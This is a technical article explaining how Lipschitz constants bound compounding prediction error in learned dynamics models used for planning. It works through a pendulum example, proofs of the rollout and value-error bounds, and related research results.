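# Lipschitz-bounded neural networks for learned dynamics models

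## Learned dynamics models and the Lipschitz constant

A dynamics model predicts a system's next state from its current state and an action. An engineer can derive one from the laws of motion or learn one by fitting a neural network to recorded data. Robots and game-playing programs use learned models to predict the results of actions before taking them. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of the distance between two outputs to the distance between their inputs. A program usually runs a dynamics model many times in a row on its own predictions, so an error at one step becomes part of the input to the next, and the Lipschitz constant limits how much the model can amplify that error at each step.

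A pendulum with a motor at its pivot makes a good running example. Its state has two numbers, the angle θ (in radians, zero when the pendulum points straight up) and the angular velocity ω (in radians per second). The action is the motor's torque u. Gymnasium's *Pendulum*, a standard benchmark for control programs, limits the torque to between −2 and 2 newton metres and the angular velocity to 8 radians per second either way. Moens, in *Pendulum*, a programming tutorial, gives the equations of motion for time steps of 0.05 seconds. With the tutorial's default constants (gravity 10, mass 1, length 1) they come to

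$$\omega' = \omega + 0.75\sin\theta + 0.15\,u, \qquad \theta' = \theta + 0.05\,\omega',$$

where the prime marks the next state. At full torque the motor changes the angular velocity by 0.3 per step, while gravity changes it by 0.75 when the pendulum is horizontal. The motor therefore cannot lift the pendulum straight up from the bottom. It has to swing it back and forth to build up speed, and a controller that looks only one step ahead will not discover this.

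### Fitting a model and running it forward

The designer of a learned model does not have these equations, only recordings of the pendulum in motion. Each record is a triple of state, action and next state. From the state (0.100, 0) with torque 1, for example, the pendulum moves to (0.111, 0.225). Nagabandi, Kahn and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning*, collected such triples from simulated walking and swimming robots by applying random actions. They then adjusted the network's weights by gradient descent to make the average squared error small:

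$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{(s,a,s')\in\mathcal D}\tfrac12\,\big\|s'-\hat f(s,a)\big\|^2 .$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the set of triples and $\hat f(s,a)$ is the predicted next state. The one-step error $\|s'-\hat f(s,a)\|$ is the distance between the actual and predicted next states when the model starts from the true current state.

To predict more than one step ahead, a program feeds the model's predictions back into it. The program starts from the true state, $\hat s_0=s_0$, and applies $\hat s_{t+1}=\hat f(\hat s_t,a_t)$ for a chosen sequence of actions. This sequence of predictions is called a rollout.

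A planner chooses actions by comparing rollouts. The planner that Nagabandi and colleagues used draws many random action sequences, rolls the model out under each, and adds up the reward at each step. For the pendulum, that reward is $-(\theta^2+0.1\,\omega^2+0.001\,u^2)$, which is highest when the pendulum stands upright and still. The planner picks the sequence with the highest total, carries out only its first action, observes the new state and plans again. This scheme is called model predictive control. Frequent replanning corrects for some of the model's errors, but each choice still depends on the model's predictions many steps ahead.

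Those distant predictions can be badly wrong even when the one-step error is small. Suppose the pendulum is balanced upright, at rest, with the motor off, so it stays at (0, 0). Suppose also that a learned model's only error is to add 0.02 radians, about one degree, to every angle it predicts. Its rollout is then as follows.

| Step | Predicted angle | Predicted angular velocity | Distance from the true state |
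|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.041 | 0.015 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 0.063 | 0.046 | 0.078 |
| 10 | 0.347 | 0.875 | 0.941 |

At the second step, the model starts from a pendulum that leans by 0.02 radians. It correctly predicts that gravity speeds up a leaning pendulum, but the real pendulum is upright and does not move this way. After ten steps, or half a second of motion, the distance between the predicted and real states is 47 times the one-step error. If the errors merely added up, the distance would be 0.06 after three steps and 0.2, ten times the one-step error, after ten. This faster growth is called compounding error. *SkyJEPA* (2026), which presents a learned model for flying quadrotors, also explains that the error compounds because the program evaluates the model at each step at a state that the accumulated error has already shifted.

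A planner makes model errors more harmful, because it searches for high predicted reward and some of the highest predictions are mistakes. For this reason, *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) treats compounding error as a problem of decision-making as well as prediction. Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) give two examples in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*. In a ball-in-cup task, the planner exploited a learned model in which the ball could pass through the top of the cup. With another model, it found actions that left a humanoid figure floating in mid-air.

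### The Lipschitz constant

How fast a rollout can drift depends on how much the model enlarges differences between inputs. The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output distance to input distance over all pairs of distinct inputs (strictly, the least upper bound). For a straight line $f(x)=Kx+b$, the ratio is $|K|$ for every pair, so the constant is $|K|$. For a curve, the ratio varies from pair to pair; the sine function, for example, has constant 1, its steepest slope. The function $x^2$ has constant 2 between −1 and 1, but no Lipschitz constant on the whole real line, because its slope grows without bound.

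The definition carries over to vectors once there is a way to measure distance:

$$L(f)=\sup_{x\neq y}\frac{\|f(x)-f(y)\|}{\|x-y\|}.$$

The symbol sup means the least upper bound, and $\|\cdot\|$ is usually Euclidean length. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, call a function K-Lipschitz if a finite K bounds the ratio of output distance to input distance over all pairs of inputs. When K is below 1, the function is a contraction, which brings every pair of points closer together.

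Checking all pairs is hopeless for a neural network. Derivatives give a way round it. The Jacobian $J(x)$ of a function is the matrix of partial derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs, and near $x$ the function acts on small differences as this matrix does. For the pendulum, with respect to the state,

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}1+0.0375\cos\theta & 0.05\\ 0.75\cos\theta & 1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_{\text{upright}}=\begin{pmatrix}1.0375 & 0.05\\ 0.75 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

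The spectral norm of a matrix, $\|J\|_2$, is its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For the upright pendulum it is 1.478, so the worst small error, a lean combined with a velocity in the same direction, grows by almost half in a single step.

The Frobenius norm, $\|J\|_F$, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, here 1.625. It is easier to compute than the spectral norm and never smaller, so it can serve as a safe overestimate. *Dreaming Smoothly and Sample Efficiently with Gradient Penalized Latent Dynamics* (Sonigra and Kumar, 2026) shows that the squared Frobenius norm divided by the number of inputs is the average squared stretch over all directions. For the upright pendulum, that average corresponds to a stretch of about 1.15, well below the worst case. The Frobenius norm can exceed the spectral norm by more in higher dimensions.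 For example, a 100-by-100 identity matrix has a spectral norm of 1 and a Frobenius norm of 10.

On a convex region, one that contains the straight segment between any two of its points, the Lipschitz constant equals the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) gives the result for functions with several outputs, and the argument is short. Walking along the segment from $x$ to $y$ and adding up the changes gives

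$$f(y)-f(x)=\int_0^1 J\big(x+t(y-x)\big)\,(y-x)\,dt .$$

Each piece of this sum stretches $y-x$ by at most the largest spectral norm along the segment, so the total does too. A small enough step from the point with the largest norm, in the direction the derivative there stretches most, gives a ratio arbitrarily close to that norm. Convexity matters because it keeps the segment inside the region where the norms are known. On a region made of two separate intervals 0.1 apart, with $f=0$ on one and $f=1$ on the other, the derivative is zero everywhere but the Lipschitz constant is 10.

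Many networks use the ReLU function, max(0, x), which has no derivative at its kink at zero. In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, Jordan and Dimakis (2020) extend the result to these networks. At a kink, they replace the single Jacobian with the set of Jacobians at nearby smooth points and all their weighted averages.

For the pendulum, the spectral norm is largest where cos θ = 1, so the Lipschitz constant of the true dynamics is 1.478. That figure depends on the units, and falls to 1.21 if angular velocity is measured in units of 3.87 radians per second. Nagabandi and colleagues, like many others, rescale their data to zero mean and unit standard deviation before training, and a constant for the rescaled variables is in general not the constant in physical units. The choice of coordinates can also determine whether a finite constant exists. Moens's code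 wraps the angle back into the range from −π to π, so two nearly identical hanging pendulums can end up with angles about 2π apart, and the dynamics then have no finite Lipschitz constant. Gymnasium avoids the problem by reporting the cosine and sine of the angle.

### Which constant

A global Lipschitz constant applies to all pairs of inputs, while a local one applies only to pairs within a chosen region. Between 80 and 100 degrees from upright, the pendulum's local constant is 1.09, compared with 1.478 globally. The difference can be much larger for a neural network, because it also produces outputs for states that the system never reaches. Sonigra and Kumar object to global constraints because the steepest part of the function may lie in a region that is rare or irrelevant. A local constant, however, guarantees nothing once a rollout leaves the region.

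A dynamics model also has two kinds of input. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, define the constant in the state by comparing two states under the same action and then taking the worst action:

$$K=\sup_{a}\ \sup_{s_1\neq s_2}\frac{\|f(s_1,a)-f(s_2,a)\|}{\|s_1-s_2\|}.$$

The Lipschitz constant in the state, with the action held fixed, is relevant to compounding error because the rollout and the real system receive the same actions and differ only in their states. It also doesn't require a distance between actions, which may be as different as "left" and "jump". The constant in the action is defined by holding the state fixed and varying the action. For the pendulum, it is 0.150 everywhere. A single constant for state and action together is at least as large as either, so bounding it also limits how strongly the model can respond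 to the motor.

The third distinction is whether the network outputs the next state (a direct model) or the change in state (a residual model). A residual model adds the predicted change $g(s,a)$ to the current state, so $\hat f(s,a)=s+g(s,a)$. Nagabandi and colleagues chose the residual form because successive states are so similar, especially at short time steps, that a direct network struggles to learn the effect of the action. Lutter and colleagues report more stable long-term predictions with the residual form, and *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses it for long rollouts.

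Whether a model is residual matters when setting a limit on its Lipschitz constant, because the constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants. Copying the state has constant 1, so if the network $g$ has constant $K_g$, the whole model has constant at most $1+K_g$. Capping the network at 0.5 therefore caps the model at 1.5. For the pendulum, $K_g$ is 0.751, so the rule gives 1.751, while the true constant is 1.478. The rule can never certify a contraction, because its bound is never below 1. For example, the model $\hat f(s)=s-0.5s$ halves every difference, but the rule gives 1.5.

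### Constants multiply

When one function feeds another, the Lipschitz constant of the combination is at most the product of the two constants:

$$L(g\circ f)\le L(g)\,L(f).$$

If $f$ enlarges a difference by a factor of at most $L(f)$, and $g$ enlarges the result by a factor of at most $L(g)$, then applying both enlarges it by at most the product $L(g)L(f)$. Applied to the layers of a network, this rule bounds the whole network using one weight matrix at a time. It also applies to the steps of a rollout. If one step enlarges a difference in state by a factor of at most $K$, two rollouts that start a distance $d$ apart and use the same actions are at most $K^n d$ apart after $n$ steps. The product is only an upper bound, because the direction that one function stretches most may not be the direction that the next stretches most. For example, two steps of the pendulum near upright enlarge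 a difference by a factor of at most 2.11, while the product is 2.18. The gap can become very large over many layers or steps.

The idea of controlling this constant in a learned dynamics model comes from Asadi and colleagues, who used the composition rule to bound a model's error over many steps and tested constrained networks on the pendulum and on a pole balanced on a cart. Compounding error was familiar long before, and they cite Lorenz's 1972 question about a butterfly in Brazil and a tornado in Texas. Planning with learned models is also older, and *LaLa-World* (2026) traces it to Sutton's work of 1991. Much current work uses the name "world models" for dynamics models in which an agent plans or trains, often with a learned internal (latent) state instead of raw images. *World Models* (2026), a survey, lists MuZero, which surpassed human players at Go, chess and shogi without access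 to the rules, and TD-MPC2, a single model that handles 80 control tasks. *Self-Supervised Latent Action-Conditioned World Modeling for Time Series* (2026) adds Dreamer 4, which trains its agent entirely inside rollouts, and V-JEPA 2-AC, which plans the movements of robot arms. Most of these systems put no explicit limit on the Lipschitz constant, but *Koopman Dreamer* (2026) caps the spectral norm of the linear part of its latent dynamics, and Sonigra and Kumar add a gradient penalty to DreamerV3, which discourages large derivatives during training.

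## How the constant bounds prediction error over many steps

The total error after any number of rollout steps is at most the sum of the one-step errors, each enlarged or shrunk by the steps that follow it. This bound depends only on the number of steps, the size of the one-step error, and a Lipschitz constant.

### The bound for deterministic dynamics

Let $f$ be the true dynamics and $\hat f$ the model. The real system and the rollout start from the same state and receive the same actions. The distance between them after $t$ steps is $e(t)=\|\hat s_t-s_t\|$, so $e(0)=0$. Suppose the one-step error never exceeds Δ, and let $L$ be the model's Lipschitz constant in the state. Then

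$$\begin{aligned}
e(t+1)&=\|\hat f(\hat s_t,a_t)-f(s_t,a_t)\|\\
&\le\|\hat f(\hat s_t,a_t)-\hat f(s_t,a_t)\|+\|\hat f(s_t,a_t)-f(s_t,a_t)\|\\
&\le L\,e(t)+\Delta .
\end{aligned}$$

The second line applies the triangle inequality, using the model's prediction from the true state as the intermediate point. The first distance on that line is between the model's predictions from two states that are $e(t)$ apart, so it is at most $L\,e(t)$. The second distance is the one-step error, which is at most Δ.

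Applying the inequality repeatedly gives $e(1)\le\Delta$, then $e(2)\le L\Delta+\Delta$, then $e(3)\le L^2\Delta+L\Delta+\Delta$, and in general

$$e(n)\le\Delta\,(1+L+\dots+L^{n-1})=\Delta\,\frac{L^n-1}{L-1}\quad(L\neq1),\qquad e(n)\le n\Delta\quad(L=1).$$

Each term in the sum comes from the error made at one step. The first step's error passes through the model another $n-1$ times, so its weight is $L^{n-1}$, while the last step's error has weight 1. With $L=1.5$ and ten steps, the first error counts about 38 times as much as the last. The table gives the sum of these weights, which multiplies Δ.

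| Lipschitz constant | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| 1.2 | 26 | 187 | 45,500 |
| 1.5 | 113 | 6,650 | 1.3 billion |

*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) separates the same three regimes. When $L<1$, old errors fade and the total error stays under $\Delta/(1-L)$ however long the rollout is. When $L=1$, the bound grows in proportion to the number of steps, and when $L>1$ it grows geometrically. More accurate one-step predictions help only a little in the geometric regime. Halving $\Delta$ halves the bound, but with $L=1.5$ the bound doubles again in less than two steps. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026), which proves the bound in the same way, concludes that one-step training controls planning only indirectly.

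For the pendulum, whose constant is 1.478, the multiplier at ten steps is about 102. The flawed model that adds 0.02 radians to every predicted angle has the same constant, because adding a fixed amount does not change the differences between predictions. The bound on its error after ten steps is therefore 102 × 0.02 = 2.04, and the actual error was 0.94.

### Random transitions

Many systems are partly random. If gusts of wind push the pendulum, a good model predicts a probability distribution over next states, and measuring its error requires a distance between distributions. Asadi and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. It is the smallest average distance over which one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other:

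$$W(\mu_1,\mu_2)=\inf_{j}\ \mathbb E_{(s_1,s_2)\sim j}\,\|s_1-s_2\| .$$

Here $j$ ranges over all ways of pairing states from $\mu_1$ with states from $\mu_2$ that respect both distributions.

A simplified version of their example shows the reason for this choice. Suppose a particle jumps 1 metre to the left or right at random, and a model predicts jumps of 1.01 metres. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, is infinite because the model gives zero probability to the places where the particle lands. The total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event, is at its maximum of 1. Both measures have the same values for a model that predicts jumps of 50 metres. The Wasserstein distance is 0.01 for the first model and 49 for the second. Using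 it assumes that distance between states matters for the task. In a simulation by Asadi and colleagues, it tracked planning error better than the alternatives when nearby states had similar rewards, but had no advantage when rewards were random.

The bound also needs a Lipschitz constant for random dynamics. Asadi and colleagues describe a random transition as a random choice among deterministic functions, where the probabilities may depend on the action but not on the state. For the windy pendulum, each gust strength gives one such function. The constant $K_F$ is the largest Lipschitz constant among these functions. Gusts that only add to the torque leave $K_F$ at 1.478. In a grid world where a robot sometimes slips sideways, $K_F$ is 2, because a wall can stop one of two neighbouring robots while the other moves on.

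This description makes it possible to follow two distributions forward together. Pair up their states as cheaply as possible, and then apply the same gust to both members of each pair. Each pair's distance grows by a factor of at most $K_F$, so the Wasserstein distance does too. From there the proof follows the deterministic one, with $W$ in place of ordinary distance. If the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions is at most Δ for every state and action, Theorem 1 of Asadi and colleagues gives

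$$W(\hat T^n,T^n)\le\Delta\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\bar K^{\,i},\qquad \bar K=\min\{K_F,K_T\},$$

where $\hat T^n$ and $T^n$ are the predicted and true distributions after $n$ steps, and $K_T$ is the Lipschitz constant of the true system. When nothing is random, the Wasserstein distance between two certain outcomes is the ordinary distance between them, and the theorem reduces to the deterministic bound.

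### The model's constant or the system's

The theorem can use the smaller of the two constants because the triangle inequality works with either of two intermediate points. The derivation above went through the model's prediction from the true state. Going instead through the true system's response to the predicted state gives

$$e(t+1)\le\|\hat f(\hat s_t,a_t)-f(\hat s_t,a_t)\|+\|f(\hat s_t,a_t)-f(s_t,a_t)\|\le\Delta+L_f\,e(t),$$

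where $L_f$ is the Lipschitz constant of the true system. So if a pendulum model has a constant of 3, the theorem already uses the pendulum's 1.478. Retraining the model until its constant falls to 1.478 leaves the stated bound exactly where it was. A constant below 1.478 would lower the sum, but such a model cannot reproduce the pendulum's steepest behaviour, so Δ would rise.

Theorem 1 as stated gives no reason to lower a model's constant to the system's. The reason comes from where the model has to be accurate. The theorem assumes a one-step error of at most Δ at every state, but neither proof needs that much. The proof with the model's constant uses the error only at true states, and *ATLAS* (Fang, Yao and Cheng, 2026) states its version this way, assuming accuracy only along true trajectories. The proof with the system's constant uses the error at states the model itself has reached.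 *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) accordingly assumes accuracy on a set that contains the states the rollouts visit.

Suppose a one-dimensional system stays wherever it starts, so $f(s)=s$ and its Lipschitz constant is 1, and all the recordings come from $s=0$. The model $\hat f(s)=0.01+3s$ has a one-step error of only 0.01 at $s=0$, but its rollout from 0 goes to 0.01, 0.04 and 0.13, and reaches 295 after ten steps. The system's constant of 1 does not prevent this, because the model's one-step error grows as the rollout moves away from the data. After nine steps the rollout is at 98, where the one-step error is 197.

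The model $\hat f(s)=0.01+s$ fits the recordings equally well, but its constant is 1. After ten steps it has drifted by 0.1, ten times the one-step error. So if the model's constant is as low as the system's, one-step accuracy on true states is enough for a good bound, and recordings of the real system contain true states. The model's constant is also more practical to work with, because a designer can limit it, whereas the real system's constant is usually unknown.

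Measuring Δ on recordings is still not straightforward, because the bound requires the largest error and a test set gives an average. Fang and colleagues' lemma also requires the model to be accurate along the true trajectory of every action sequence the planner considers, including those the robot never tries.

### How tight the bound is

Asadi and colleagues show that the bound cannot be improved in general. If a one-dimensional system $f(s)=Ks$, with $K$ positive, and a model $\hat f(s)=Ks+\Delta$ run from the same starting state, they differ after $n$ steps by exactly $\Delta(1+K+\dots+K^{n-1})$. Each step multiplies the accumulated error by the full factor $K$ and adds a new error of the same sign.

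With more dimensions, both of these can fail, and the bound can then be far too pessimistic. Consider a linear model that multiplies the state by

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&1\\0&0.9\end{pmatrix}.$$

This system is stable because both eigenvalues are 0.9, so any difference between two states eventually shrinks toward zero. Its spectral norm, however, is 1.53, because each step adds the full value of the second coordinate to the first. At 20 steps, the bound is about 9,300 times the one-step error. A constant one-step error in the worst direction grows to only 62 times its size by then, and never exceeds about 101 times however long the rollout continues. Even if the error changes direction at every step in the way that maximizes the total, the total stays below 110 times the one-step error.

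The matrix cannot stretch a difference by the maximum amount at every step, because the largest stretch turns a difference in the second coordinate into one in the first, which the matrix then shrinks by a tenth at each step. Similarly, a small disturbance makes the hanging pendulum swing back and forth, but the swings don't grow, even though the spectral norm of the pendulum's Jacobian is 1.41.

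Measuring growth over many steps directly avoids multiplying worst cases. Bhand and Joshi (2026), in *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry*, took pairs of latent states, ran a learned model for 20 steps from both with the same actions, and divided the final distance by the initial one. On the pendulum, the 95th percentile of this ratio was 2.5, which corresponds to average growth of less than 5% per step. Adding a training term that rewards agreement between rollouts and the true latent states reduced the ratio to 1.7. On the pole-and-cart task, it was about 3 with or without that term. These figures aren't directly comparable with 1.478, because the model's latent coordinates differ from the pendulum's physical ones, but they suggest that typical differences grow much more slowly than the worst case allows. However, the statistic comes from 240 random pairs and excludes the 5% with the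 largest growth, and a planner searching for high predicted reward may well end up in that 5%.

### Measuring distance differently

A common reply to the matrix example is that 1.53 comes from a poor choice of distance. If a difference in the second coordinate counts ten times as much as one in the first, the constant of $A$ is 0.951, so the system is a contraction in the new distance. A one-step error of length 1 can have length 10 in this distance. With that factor included, the error after 20 steps is at most 130 times the one-step error, and after any number of steps it is at most 206 times. The 20-step bound is about twice the true worst case, while the original bound was 150 times too high.

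The change of units that lowers the pendulum's constant to 1.21 works in the same way, by reducing overestimation. For the flawed model, the bound at ten steps becomes 0.55 in the new distance, compared with an actual error of 0.41. No choice of norm can lower the constant further, because the pendulum is unstable near the upright position, where one combination of lean and velocity grows by a factor of 1.21 at each step in any units.

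For nonlinear systems, a good measure is hard to find by hand. Manek and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models*, therefore learn one together with the dynamics. It is a Lyapunov function $V$, which is zero at a resting point and positive everywhere else. If $V$ falls along every trajectory, the system must settle at the resting point. One network outputs a proposed change in the state, and another computes $V$. If the proposed change would not reduce $V$ fast enough, the model subtracts the smallest multiple of $V$'s gradient that corrects this. The network for $V$ is convex in its input (an optional invertible warp of the input relaxes this), so $V$ has no other local minimum where the state could get stuck. The guarantee holds over the whole state space, even before training.

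This only partly solves the problem of loose bounds. Manek and Kolter prove that every trajectory of the model converges to one resting point, but a bound on rollout error requires that any two trajectories approach each other, or at least separate slowly. Two states can move apart for a while even if both eventually reach the same resting point. If the real system settles at the same point as the model, the rollout error eventually vanishes, but until then the guarantee gives no limit proportional to Δ. The guarantee also excludes systems that should not settle, such as a pendulum without friction.

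In a latent world model, training determines the distances between states, because the learned encoder sets each state's position. An encoder that shrinks the whole latent space tenfold also shrinks Δ tenfold without improving the predictions. Fang and colleagues bound how far a planner's choice can fall short of the best candidate. Their bound includes the rollout error and terms for distorted distances between states and for a latent space of the wrong scale. Their training method keeps the relative distances between latent states close to those between the encoder's intermediate image features, and holds the overall spread near a fixed standard. In a navigation task with two rooms, planning success rose from 74.8% to 87.0% on episodes close to the training data, and from 41.2% to 61.0% on less familiar ones. The gains on two manipulation tasks were modest. The method does not target the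 Lipschitz constant, so these results support paying attention to latent distances but do not show that a smaller constant helps.

### From state error to value error

A planner cares about errors in predicted states only insofar as they change the predicted reward. The value of a state is the expected total of future rewards, in which a reward $n$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^n$ times as much as an immediate one, for a discount factor γ below 1. Suppose the reward depends on the state with Lipschitz constant $K_R$. By a standard duality theorem for the Wasserstein distance, the expected rewards at step $n$ under the model and the real system then differ by at most $K_R$ times the Wasserstein distance at that step. Adding up over all steps gives Theorem 2 of Asadi and colleagues:

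$$|V_T(s)-V_{\hat T}(s)|\le\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\gamma^n K_R\,\Delta\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\bar K^{\,i}=\frac{\gamma K_R\Delta}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma\bar K)} .$$

The sum is finite only if $\gamma\bar K<1$, so Asadi and colleagues require $\bar K$ to lie in $[0,1/\gamma)$. The bound is exact in their one-dimensional example if the dynamics and the reward are both linear.

The condition is strict, since γ = 0.95 requires a constant below 1.053. The multiplier of $K_R\Delta$ rises from 131 at $\bar K=0.9$ to 380 at 1 and about 1,580 at 1.04. The pendulum's constant of 1.478 would require a γ below 0.68, at which a reward half a second ahead counts for 2% of an immediate one. The value error is not necessarily large when the condition fails. For example, the pendulum's reward lies between −16.3 and 0, so its value error cannot exceed $16.3/(1-\gamma)$.

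The theorem treats the system as having a single action. It also covers a controller that reacts to the state if the controller is counted as part of the dynamics, with $\bar K$ as the constant of the combined system. Feedback can lower that constant. Near upright, a controller that applies a torque of $-5\theta$ cancels the pull of gravity and lowers the constant from 1.478 to 1.025. That is low enough for the theorem to apply with γ = 0.95, as long as the pendulum stays within about 0.4 radians of upright, where the motor can supply the torque.

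The value bound can also be split in a useful way. Asadi and colleagues prove that the value function itself has a Lipschitz constant of at most $K_R/(1-\gamma\bar K)$, with the constant of the dynamics in place of $\bar K$. Writing $K_V$ for the value function's constant, the bound takes the form $\gamma K_V\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. This form holds whenever the values are bounded, even if $\gamma\bar K$ is above 1. To see this, split the difference between the two values after one step:

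$$V_T(s)-V_{\hat T}(s)=\gamma\big(\mathbb E_{T}V_T-\mathbb E_{\hat T}V_T\big)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{\hat T}\big(V_T-V_{\hat T}\big).$$

The first term is at most $\gamma K_V\Delta$, and the second is at most $\gamma$ times the largest gap between the two value functions, so this gap is at most $\gamma K_V\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. The steepness of the dynamics no longer appears in the bound, which suggests limiting the steepness of the value function instead of the model's.

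In *Is Model Ensemble Necessary?*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied MBPO, an algorithm that trains a controller on data from learned models. MBPO works much better with an ensemble of seven probabilistic models than with one deterministic model, even though the two have similar one-step errors. Zheng and colleagues found that the value network trained with the ensemble had a much smaller estimated Lipschitz constant. They argue that the ensemble's varied predictions act as noise, which smooths the value network.

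To test this, they kept a single deterministic model and smoothed the value network directly. One version capped the spectral norm of every weight matrix, which limits the network's Lipschitz constant everywhere. The other penalised changes in value under small, adversarially chosen changes to the state, which limits the constant only near the data. The local penalty matched or beat the ensemble on five simulated locomotion tasks. On the humanoid it reached the ensemble's final performance with about 60% as many steps of real interaction, and on the walker it took 45 hours of computing instead of 60. The global cap did little on the three harder tasks. On the walker, a cap tight enough to match the penalty's low value error made the controller much worse.

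Their theory suggests such a trade-off. A smaller constant reduces the effect of model errors on the value estimates, but it also restricts the choice of value functions, so the network fits its training targets less well. On a pendulum-balancing task, the best results came when the upper bound on the value network's constant was between 1,000 and 4,000. These experiments are good evidence for smoothing the value function near the data, but Zheng and colleagues did not try limiting the dynamics model, so the experiments do not show which works better.

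### Predicting the distant state directly

Li, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Myopic World Models*, draw a more radical conclusion from the same bound. They argue that $L>1$ is the norm in tasks where small differences grow, such as handling objects through contact. The pendulum and pole-and-cart models that Bhand and Joshi measured fit this view, since none of them brought the 20-step ratio below 1. Li and colleagues therefore do away with the rollout. Their network reads the starting state and the whole sequence of actions, and predicts the final state in one pass. Its error is whatever error $\delta_n$ it makes on that single prediction, and it is the better choice in terms of the bounds when

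$$\delta_n<\Delta\,(1+L+\dots+L^{n-1}).$$

As Li and colleagues acknowledge, the map from the first state to the last becomes harder to learn as the horizon grows. One reason is that this map can be very steep. Over 20 steps near upright, the pendulum enlarges some small differences in the starting state almost a hundredfold, and an accurate direct model has to do the same. Any Lipschitz limit on the network must therefore be large enough to allow that growth. A direct model also doesn't reduce how much an error in measuring the starting state grows.

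The table gives the mean squared error for a simulated running cheetah, with data from an expert controller mixed with random actions. ADM is trained on sequences of at most three steps, and MoSim is a one-step model with built-in physics.

| Steps ahead | Direct prediction | ADM | MoSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| 16 | 0.29 | 17.4 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 25.6 | 11.0 |
| 200 | 1.38 | 34.1 | diverged |

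MoSim was more accurate than direct prediction in some tests. With purely random actions, its error was lower for the cheetah at 200 steps, and its one-step error on a hopping robot was about 35 times smaller.

Much of the gain also seems to come from the training target rather than from avoiding the rollout. Li and colleagues retrained ADM, which processes the actions one after another, to predict up to 100 steps ahead. On the humanoid at 200 steps, its error fell from 0.89 to 0.35, close to the direct model's 0.32. One-step training weights every step equally, but in an expanding system the early errors contribute most to the final error, as the powers of $L$ in the bound indicate. Training on the final state accounts for this. Short-range prediction got worse, however, with ADM's one-step error rising from 0.14 to 0.34. Li and colleagues measured only prediction accuracy, so whether a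 planner would do better with a direct model remains open.

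## How the constant bounds error away from the training data

The bounds on rollout error assume a known one-step error, but a designer can measure that error only at recorded states and actions. If the system and the model both have known Lipschitz constants, those constants limit how much each can change between nearby inputs, so a small error at one input limits the error at inputs near it.

### Distance from the nearest recording

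Let $x$ stand for a state and action together, and let $K$ and $L$ be the constants of the system and the model in both. Suppose the model's error at a recorded input $x_i$ is ε, and $x$ is a new input at distance $r$ from it. The triangle inequality, applied by way of $x_i$, gives

$$\begin{aligned}
\|\hat f(x)-f(x)\|&\le\|\hat f(x)-\hat f(x_i)\|+\|\hat f(x_i)-f(x_i)\|+\|f(x_i)-f(x)\|\\
&\le Lr+\varepsilon+Kr=\varepsilon+(K+L)\,r .
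\end{aligned}$$

This holds for every recording, so the smallest bound applies. It usually comes from the nearest recording, though a more distant recording with a smaller error can give a smaller one.

For the pendulum, the Lipschitz constant in state and action together is 1.483. If a model has the same constant and an error of 0.005 at some recorded input, the error bound at a distance of 0.1 from that input is 0.30, which is as much as the motor can change the angular velocity in one step. The true and predicted next states both include the current state, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so $K$ and $L$ can be the constants of the change in state instead. For the pendulum that constant is 0.766, which lowers the bound to 0.16.

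Unless a designer limits a network's Lipschitz constant $L$, it may be too large to give a useful error bound. *Data-Efficient System Identification via Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2024) reports upper bounds on $L$ that average 18.9 for ordinary networks trained on a linear system whose own constant is 2.01.

The other constant, $K$, describes the real system, so the designer must assume it from physical knowledge or estimate it. The steepest slope between two exact recordings is a lower limit on $K$, but *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (Keslin, 2026) points out that samples cannot give an upper limit unless they include every input. *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) explains that a single pair of points can make the constant arbitrarily high even if the function is nearly flat everywhere else. A robot's foot touching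 the ground can produce such a pair. *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) studies a rule that takes the smallest constant consistent with the data and raises it as new data arrive. This estimate converges to the true constant but may be too low until then.

Convergence can also be slow. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) bounds the probability that $n$ uniform samples in $d$ dimensions fail to give a good estimate by $3\exp(-n\kappa\delta^{2d-1})$, where δ is the tolerated shortfall and κ depends on the dimension. For δ = 0.1, the number of samples this bound requires is proportional to $10^7$ in four dimensions and $10^{23}$ in twelve.

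### Corrective examples for imitation learning

*CCIL* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the nearest-recording bound to train controllers that copy an expert. A small mistake can take such a controller to a state the expert never visited, where it has no example to follow. *CCIL* therefore fits a dynamics model with a penalty on steep local slopes and uses it to generate extra examples. Each pairs a state near the expert's path with an action that the model predicts will lead back to the path.

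One of their theorems covers examples that keep the expert's action and change only the state. It gives the bound above, with distance measured in the state alone. The constants need to hold only near the demonstration, so a collision elsewhere does not affect the bound. The method also discards any example too far from the data, which directly limits the error bound.

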